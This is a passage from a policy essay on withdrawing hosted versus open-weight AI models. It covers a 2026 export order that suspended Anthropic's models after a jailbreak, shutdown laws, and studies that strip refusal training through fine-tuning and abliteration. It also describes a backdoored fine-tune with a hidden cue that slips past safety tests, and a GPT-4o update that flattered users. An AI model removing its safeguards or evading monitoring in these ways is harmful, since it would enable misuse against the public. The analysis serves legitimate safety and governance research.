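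At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Bloomberg obtained a copy and described it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published in The Straits Times. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any destination or transfer it to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) pointed out that the rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

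The reason came out later. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the letter expressed a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained that Lutnick had given no details, but it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The company later explained that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

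Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that authority. Other specialists doubted that it applied, since customers use a hosted model remotely and export regulations do not control remote access. The government was already in conflict with Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government had also put the company on a national security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

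The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. By 12:25 the next morning, just over seven hours after the letter arrived, Kahn (2026) had reported the suspension in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its older models kept working, so customers could still use Claude, though not the version they had perhaps just started to rely on.

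### What changed before Fable 5 came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government in an open letter on 14 June to lift the restrictions. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Customers using it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services waited somewhat longer.

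Anthropic trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the exchange and blocks dangerous requests. The company's account of the changes does not mention retraining Fable 5 itself. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* found that some users reported worse performance and more restricted answers on coding and biology after the model returned.

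This is an ordinary use of the power to patch. Anthropic changed one component on the machines that served the model, and every customer got the new version, including some who evidently didn't want it. If those customers had held the weights, they could have kept running Fable 5 without the classifier, which is a separate program that the model doesn't need in order to run.

The other changes were promises to the government. For models that advance AI capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards. It will tell them about significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government tests, and work on shared standards with other companies. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In a later post, Anthropic set out grades from 0 to 4, based on how much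 a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

If a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, it gets the lowest grade regardless of the other three measures. This rule is close to marginal risk, and it suits Anthropic's view of the June incident. The company says every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in finding this. But it also says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

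### What the switch could do

Anthropic could stop every use of Fable 5 at once, including uses it didn't know about, without having to identify the people who had found the bypass or might find another. The suspension also gave Anthropic time to build and test a fix, and when Fable 5 returned, nobody was still running the version from 9 June. Microsoft couldn't do any of this for WizardLM-2 once other people had the files.

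Suspending Fable 5 could not affect anything it had already produced. Customers had used it for three days and could keep any code, advice or lists of software flaws they had received. If an attacker had used those days to find a serious vulnerability in a bank's software, the attacker would still have known about it after the suspension, and the bank would still have had to fix it. For this kind of harm, the useful measure is how much people can get out of a model before its host reacts.

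The shutdown also applied to every user, including the security teams that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems. A host can only exclude particular users if it knows enough about them to tell them apart, and Anthropic had no reliable record of its users' nationalities. It could partially restore Mythos 5 on 26 June because a short list of known organisations is much easier to check than the general public. Hosts could collect more information in advance, but they would have to ask every user for identity documents so that a government could one day exclude some of them.

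The suspension probably didn't prevent much harm. The models that could reproduce the demonstration stayed available throughout, and Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Even if the order was a mistake, it shows that the release of a hosted model can be reversed. It also shows that the host does not always decide when to withdraw a model. Customers of a hosted model depend on the host and on any government that can give the host orders. Supporters of open weights soon cited this dependence as a reason to hold one's own copy.

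### Laws that assume a switch

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train, would have required developers, before they began training, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. As first introduced, the bill defined a shutdown broadly enough to cover all copies of a model and any models derived from it. Supporters of open models objected that no developer could comply after publishing weights.

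The version that the legislature passed in August 2024 narrowed the clause, defining a full shutdown as stopping a model's training and any copies or derivatives that the developer controlled. Lawmakers also wanted developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which is the most serious way it could harm legitimate users.

This made the duty possible to fulfil, but it also required the least of developers who had given up the most control. A company could have published a model's weights, switched off its own servers and complied in full while thousands of other copies kept running. The bill addressed that danger before release, by forbidding developers to make a model public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. For open weights, that rule would have mattered far more than the shutdown duty. Governor Gavin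 Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them. SB 53, the narrower law that California adopted a year later, has no shutdown duty.

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

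The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from the law on physical products, where a manufacturer can ask buyers to return a faulty toaster. The EU AI Act defines withdrawal as a measure to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as a measure to have a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. Both definitions cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and the Act has no equivalent definitions for models. The meaning is still clear enough for a hosted model, because the provider can stop serving it in Europe.

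For an open-weight model, withdrawal could mean removing the official download page and asking sites such as Hugging Face to remove copies. Recall is harder to interpret. The word "aiming" suggests that a provider could comply by making a serious attempt, for instance by warning known users and telling companies that run the model to stop. Authorities could also act against businesses in Europe that had built the model into their products. None of this would reach private copies, and the provider usually has no list of who downloaded the model. The power would probably achieve about as much as Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, plus some pressure on companies that authorities can identify.

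US export law fits weights better than hosted access, because sending a file abroad is much closer to exporting something than answering questions from a server in the United States. But Lutnick's order was so effective only because Anthropic's customers had never received the weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order could at most have stopped it from distributing more copies. It might not have done even that, because US export rules generally don't cover software that is already public. Anyone who had downloaded the model in the three days before the order would still have it, without the classifiers.

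## Removing safeguards: Llama 2-Chat on private machines and GPT-3.5 Turbo on a hosted service

A downloaded model does not come with separate filters like the one Anthropic built for Fable 5, which run on the host's machines. The only safeguard in the weights themselves is the model's training to refuse. In 2023, several research teams measured how much a model still refuses after other people train it further. Two of them used Llama 2-Chat, the chatbot version of Llama 2, which anyone could download. Another team also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which never left OpenAI's computers, and people who doubt that weights are a special case still cite the result.

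### What refusal training changes

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pre-training, by learning to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it to act as an assistant and to refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, describes three steps in this safety training. First, Meta trained the model to imitate safe answers that people had written to hostile prompts. Next, a second model scored answers for safety, and Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to produce answers that scored highly. Finally, Meta put an instruction to be safe and responsible before each prompt, collected the model's answers, and trained it to answer the same way without the instruction.

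According to *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), Meta hired over 350 people for just the first step of building Llama 2-Chat's safeguards, and human reviewers found far fewer safety violations in Llama 2-Chat than in ChatGPT on 2,000 hostile prompts.

But all three steps act on the model's answers. A model with weights θ gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, written p(y | x; θ). Fine-tuning on examples looks for a small change to the weights, Δθ, that makes the sum of

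−log p(y | x; θ + Δθ)

over all the examples as small as possible. In other words, it makes the example answers as likely as possible. If the examples are refusals, the model becomes likelier to refuse. Nothing in the sum rewards it for forgetting chemistry, so for the most part it doesn't. Anyone who can change the weights can also repeat the calculation with different examples.

Gade and colleagues show how three versions of Llama 2-Chat responded to a request for a scam email. The version from before safety training wrote one, Meta's finished version refused, and the researchers' altered copy wrote one. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, by researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that larger Llama 3 models showed greater dangerous abilities once the researchers had removed the safeguards. Relying on refusals alone therefore becomes riskier for a developer as models become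 more capable.

### Llama 2-Chat without its refusals

Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 training a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. The copy refused about 2% of 520 harmful instructions, whereas Meta's version refused 99%. They counted these refusals crudely, by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so they wrote a second test of 783 questions covering seven kinds of misuse. They hired three contractors to judge the answers without knowing which model had written them. The altered model followed 99.5% of the instructions in most categories and 90% of the requests for hate speech. On eight standard tests of general ability, it performed about as well as the original, slightly worse on most and slightly better on one.

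The researchers estimated that training the original 13-billion-parameter model had cost about $553,000 in computing time, at least 2,700 times what they spent on altering it. They did not publish their altered weights, their data or their method, but versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon without guardrails were already on Hugging Face. Among those based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the one ranked highest on Hugging Face's leaderboard refused 13% of the 520 instructions, more than the researchers' model did.

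In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) repeated the exercise on the largest version, the most capable open-weight model when it was released. They again spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor. Refusals on the 783 questions fell from 95% to 0.6%. The rate stayed below 2% when the team added 103 questions about copyright, a subject their training examples had not covered. The altered model kept its general ability, scoring 63% on a broad test of knowledge, against 62% for the original.

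The team also tried a simple jailbreak on Meta's unaltered models, which still refused 35% to 55% of requests. Changing the weights was more effective and worked on nearly all requests.

These studies measured whether models would comply with harmful requests, which is easier to test than how dangerous their answers are. A model that responds to a request for weapon-making instructions may give wrong ones, and only one person rated how useful the 13-billion-parameter model's answers were. Lermen and colleagues thought the models of that time posed limited risk. They were concerned about a later model with abilities that nobody had noticed before release, since publishing weights is "an action that cannot be reversed".

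### From $200 to ten minutes

Removing safety training soon became faster and cheaper. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), it took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The researchers removed it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version on a free Google service. The price had dropped from the earlier $200 by a factor of up to 80 in less than a year, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the $200 was an upper limit that also covered preparing the training examples.

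Only one person has to pay to remove a model's safeguards, so the price per model may not be the most important number. *Badllama 3* notes that this person can save the change as a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of Llama can add to it. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expect many users to lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. That is reasonable, but users who download a model someone else has altered don't need the skill.

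By 2026, people needed little skill even to remove a model's safeguards themselves. In May, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested a free tool that automates abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, says that the tool removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

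The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and many of the downloads may again be automatic. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If so, Google had at most 90 minutes to notice a problem and withdraw the model before an altered version existed.

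Counts of altered models on Hugging Face vary with the search terms. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 in July under several labels. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 listings for "abliterated" alone. The tenfold rise since 2024 is too large to be explained by differences in counting, though some of these listings must be different versions of the same model, and probably few people use most of them. Peter Garraghan, founder of a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

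The companies hardly disputed any of this. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its open models before launch. A person close to Meta also pointed to pre-release assessments. GitHub, which hosts the tool, said it allows code with educational value even if someone could use it to develop malware. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, as Stokel-Walker reports, and left many others up. Some security firms want models that don't refuse because they need to imitate attackers. A host that removed every altered model would therefore also remove tools that defenders use.

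People no longer need their own hardware to run altered open-weight models. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a start-up now sells hosted access to such models, including GLM-5.3, and has not yet set up robust identity checks. Only the start-up, not a model's original developer, could ban a customer.

Researchers have tried to train refusals that survive this treatment. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on safeguards, says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that the best methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile training. He has more hope for leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models, so that the model has less to reveal when it stops refusing.

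### The same attack on OpenAI's machines

In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its service. Such hosted fine-tuning is the third of the six levels of access, two below custody.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used this service and a downloaded copy of the smallest Llama 2-Chat. They trained both models on the same kind of harmful examples, then gave them 330 requests that the two companies' rules forbid. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the share that got the worst grade. Training on ten examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20, and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama 2-Chat.

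| Model | Where the researchers altered it | Cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Their own copy | Under $200 | Refused 99% | Refused 2% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Their own copy | Under $200 | Refused 95% | Refused 0.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Their own copy | Not given | 0.3% harmful answers | 50% harmful answers |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI's service | Under $0.20 | 1.8% harmful answers | 88.8% harmful answers |

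A response can count as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer under the table's two measures, because a model may agree to a request but answer it weakly.

These results suggest that attackers don't need a copy of a model's weights to make it dangerous. The attack on the hosted model needed no hardware and cost less than a cup of coffee. It also worked better than the attack on the downloaded model, though with a hundred examples the gap narrowed to 92% for the hosted model and 80% for the downloaded one. Fine-tuning left the models' ordinary abilities intact, whereas many jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse.

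OpenAI said it screened customers' training data, but its screening flagged none of the hundred openly harmful examples. OpenAI's general moderation tool, which the researchers ran separately, flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers in that set. GPT-4 recognised all of them, so OpenAI already had a model that could have caught them. The researchers then wrote ten examples with no harmful content. Every filter they tried, including GPT-4, passed these examples, and the model trained on them gave harmful answers 87% of the time.

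Customers could also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Fine-tuning on Stanford's Alpaca examples, which many developers use to teach a model to follow instructions, raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2-Chat. A company that fine-tuned a hosted model to tutor schoolchildren might not have known that it had also made the model less safe.

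Qi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further, arguing that limits on open weights address one route to the problem "while leaving the more fundamental vulnerability untouched". If an attacker can get a compliant model through either open weights or a fine-tuning service, treating the release of weights as the dangerous step might seem arbitrary.

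### Hosted fine-tuning after 2023

The fine-tuning services remained unsafe over the next two years. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked the most powerful models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune. The altered models came close to the maximum score on a test of how willingly and how well a model answers harmful requests. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Of the four OpenAI models they checked, only GPT-4.1 mini lost some of its general knowledge.

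OpenAI screened the training data, and so did Amazon, whose service offered the Anthropic model, but Murphy and colleagues got past both screens. Google's Vertex AI service did not screen the data. Newer models appeared more vulnerable than older ones. The researchers therefore urge companies to treat releasing any model that customers can fine-tune as also releasing its "evil twin."

There is some evidence of progress. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes using OpenAI's service in June 2025 to train GPT-4o mini on Alpaca and a similar harmless dataset. The log recorded a safety evaluation of the tuned model. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added guardrails, though they couldn't tell what these were. Perhaps OpenAI had learned to limit accidental damage before it could stop a determined attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight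 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists reliable detection of disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem.

The companies were also cautious about which models they offered for fine-tuning. The best Anthropic model that Murphy and colleagues could fine-tune was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. A host can sell text queries to its strongest model and allow fine-tuning only on weaker ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't restrict fine-tuning this way, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model.

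### What a host can still do

The studies leave little doubt that hosts have been bad at preventing these attacks, but hosts are in a much better position afterwards. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-3.5 Turbo can send requests to the altered model, but it stays on OpenAI's computers and under OpenAI's control, whereas someone who alters Llama 2-Chat has their own copy of the model.

The host's first option is to change the training. When Qi and colleagues mixed a hundred examples of refusals into their hundred harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers was 23%, compared with 92% without them. That is still far too high, but a host can impose such a mixture on every customer, whereas someone training a downloaded model can leave the refusals out.

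The host can test a tuned model before letting the customer use it. Such tests work less well against customers who are deceitful than against those who are merely careless. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to only 4% of requests in an ordinary safety test, but to 63% when the requests contained a hidden cue. To catch a model like that, the host has to monitor it while the customer is using it.

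The host can do so because every request and answer passes through its machines, where it can run a filter that the customer's training doesn't affect. The harmful answers did reach Murphy and colleagues, so any such filters in 2025 were too weak to stop them. But a host can improve its filter, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. The improved filter then covers every tuned model on the service, including those tuned before the improvement.

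Once the host has noticed an attack, it can delete the tuned model and close the account. How much this helps depends on how long noticing takes. Suppose that each day the host has a 5% chance of spotting a harmful model, independently of the other days. The attacker still has it after t days with probability

0.95^t

If the developer has a 5% chance each day of shutting down the attacker's hosted model, the attacker has a 95% chance of still having it after one day, 21% after 30 days and 1% after 90. If the daily chance is only 1%, the attacker has a 40% chance of keeping it for 90 days. The developer cannot shut down a downloaded copy.

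The numbers are made up, but they show why monitoring and revoking access work better against a long fraud than against a single request. A banned attacker may still open another account. If a tuned model costs $50 to make and lasts 20 days on average, as it would at 5% a day, replacing it costs $2.50 a day. Identity checks would do more to stop such an attacker than quick deletion.

Hosts sometimes act against misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. But OpenAI learned of the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo because Qi and colleagues told the company about it, which a criminal would not have done. As far as the researchers knew, the attack had not triggered any of OpenAI's safety measures.

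The other large difference is how far an altered model can spread. A tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to one customer account. The customer can share access, but all the extra traffic goes through OpenAI, which makes the model easier to notice and lets OpenAI cut off everyone at once. Any other attacker who wants a separate model has to repeat the attack and again risk being detected. An altered Llama has to be made only once, because others can download copies. Even if the toolmaker's 13 million downloads greatly overstate the number of users, a model that a customer has tuned on a hosted service cannot spread on a comparable scale.

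Altered copies may also make hosted models less safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can study an open-weight model in private to find weaknesses that a similar closed model shares. These weaknesses would be harder to find on the closed model itself, where the provider might notice the attempts.

Legal liability offers little protection when safeguards can be removed. Qi and colleagues thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable if a person removed a model's safeguards and then caused harm with it, and the change might break the causal link between the original developer and the harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that under European guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. A ten-minute edit that reverses months of safety work may well count as minor.

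*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, co-written by Casper, suggests that before publishing a model's weights, a developer might offer fine-tuning on its own machines to see what people do with it. The developer would want to leave the training data unrestricted during this trial, so that attackers had no reason to disguise their intentions. If the results were alarming, it could still withhold the weights. The trial would make the weakness that Qi and colleagues found a source of evidence, provided that the developer looked at the results and was willing to cancel the release.

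### Closing the service

In May 2026 OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says that organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start after 7 May. From 2 July, those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer make new ones. The remaining customers can make new tuned models until 6 January 2027. They may keep using their existing ones until OpenAI retires the base models.

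OpenAI gave no safety reason for this, so it would be wrong to call it a response to the attacks. A customer who quoted the company's email in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a discussion on its forum, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Honest users lose the service along with the attackers, and this customer was unhappy because fine-tuning had been a large part of the appeal of OpenAI's services.

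The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Qi and colleagues had attacked was due for retirement in September 2024, but OpenAI exempted customers' fine-tuned copies of it. OpenAI later scheduled the removal of all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for 23 October 2026. An attacker who made a harmful version in the autumn of 2023 and escaped notice could have used it for three years. Meta cannot set a removal date for the altered copies of Llama 2-Chat that people made that same autumn.

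## Testing before an irreversible release: OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025

OpenAI could set a removal date for its customers' copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo because the weights had never left its machines. In August 2025 it gave up the ability to withdraw two new language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, by publishing their weights. It had to find any serious problem before the release, so it tried to determine how dangerous other people could make the larger model.

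Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the model as released, and an attacker can train the refusals away. The OpenAI team therefore trained copies of gpt-oss-120b for harmful uses, as an attacker would, and measured what the copies could do. They call this training malicious fine-tuning.

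### An attacker with OpenAI's methods

The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and good equipment for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. Such an attacker would be far stronger than the researchers who altered Llama 2-Chat for less than $200.

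The team trained one copy only to stop refusing requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general ability. They trained other copies to be as capable as possible in either biology, using a web browser, or cybersecurity. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI systems that improve themselves, because they thought gpt-oss was too far from a worrying level for extra training to matter.

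The biology tests covered fixing failed experiments, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, planning an attack, and tacit knowledge (the practical know-how scientists seldom write down). For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, which also included five simulated computer networks.

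OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, one of its hosted models. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in its safety rules. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that it was below High too.

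### What the tests found

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
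| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

The extra training noticeably improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. Its score on the written questions about biological threats rose above the human experts' estimated score, but it was still worse than experts at debugging protocols.

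The training improved cybersecurity performance very little. The small gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

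The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk without substantially advancing what was already possible. If anything, the comparison with other open-weight models overstated how much gpt-oss added, because none of those models had received the same harmful training, which would probably have raised their scores.

### Outside review and the decision to release

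SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on the four outside tests. The paper also lists METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among those who gave feedback. OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing, then published the weights based on these and other results.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI made this decision under its own rules and without external oversight. Outsiders supplied some of the evidence, but none of them could stop the release. Still, OpenAI published its method and results, which is more than most of its competitors did. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models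 include nothing about tests of altered versions.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, because other people have copies of the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the model was getting over 3 million downloads a month. Özcan and colleagues note that hundreds of abliterated versions, which are modified to suppress refusals, have also appeared. OpenAI had expected such versions, and its decision to release the model depended on the model being acceptable even without refusals.

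### What an attacker can add later

A test before release can only use the methods available at the time. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was fairly small, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that further pre-training on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made it more capable. An attacker can work on all three for years with the same downloaded file. People with no harmful purpose may also develop better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and helps it split up a long task.

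The difference between a host and a publisher can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose that a model becomes unacceptably dangerous at a score of T on some test, and that the developer's strongest altered version scores s. A host can release the model if s is below T, and test it again whenever someone invents a better method. A developer that publishes the weights needs

s + g < T

where g is the largest improvement that anyone will get out of those weights for as long as people use them. Nobody can measure g on the day of release.

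The cost of an attack also falls over time. If the price of a given amount of training halves every year, an attack that costs $1 million in 2025 will cost $125,000 in 2028. Wallace and colleagues gave their hypothetical attacker a budget but no deadline. Zhang argues that before testing, developers should describe the attackers they have in mind using six attributes, including money, expertise and time horizon. The time horizon may be the hardest to choose for a model that nobody can withdraw.

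In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues recommend more cautious thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because few safeguards remain after release. They wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese company that held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A more cautious threshold leaves room for g in the inequality, but that alone doesn't determine how much room is enough.

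Even for a hosted model, a developer may be unable to show that s is below T. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can at least watch how people use Opus 4.6 and change its safeguards.

### Comparison with a moving baseline

OpenAI gave extra weight to marginal risk for gpt-oss because it would be unable to intervene meaningfully after release. But Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases add up. If each developer releases a model that scores up to 3 points higher than the best existing open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability, ten releases can raise the best available score by 30 points without anyone approving a large increase.

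Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. Their comparison with o3 partly did this, because it tied gpt-oss to a fixed danger level. But models were already close to that level. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent, another hosted product, as High in biology. Wallace's team expected that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

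A year later, Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's start-up, relied on a similar comparison. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that the full weights of its language model Inkling were on Hugging Face. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which the company published on 31 July, explained the decision. Thinking Machines had run its own tests, given four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become. One of the four, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

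The company thought Inkling could add risk even if it was no more capable than its rivals, so it also considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This corrects a weakness in OpenAI's study, which treated test scores as the only measure of the risk a model added.

But the set of existing models had changed since OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2. By the time of Inkling, Kimi K2.5 was also available, and Axios reported that Thinking Machines had used data generated by Kimi K2.5 for the last phase of Inkling's training. The open release of Kimi K2.5 had thus contributed directly to Inkling, and had also raised the level that Inkling had to stay near.

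Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, from hosted use by a small group to monitored public use and hosted fine-tuning, and perhaps eventually to public weights. Inkling largely skipped the public stages because its weights and hosted fine-tuning service launched together. The company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should stop the process.

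### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Testing can give a developer reason to withhold a model, but it doesn't make the model safer to publish. Because refusals are so easy to train away, Casper has more hope for leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute rate two techniques as the most important for open-weight models: filtering training data and testing by auditors who can modify the model.

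In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the training text and others on the text without documents related to dangerous biology. A strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a second AI model in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged, so it removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

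For safety, the team tested knowledge close to the dangerous kind rather than dangerous knowledge itself. They started with a public set of multiple-choice questions on which always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they removed questions that models could answer without knowing the subject, the filtered models did no better than chance on one of the two remaining tests, and they matched the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology.

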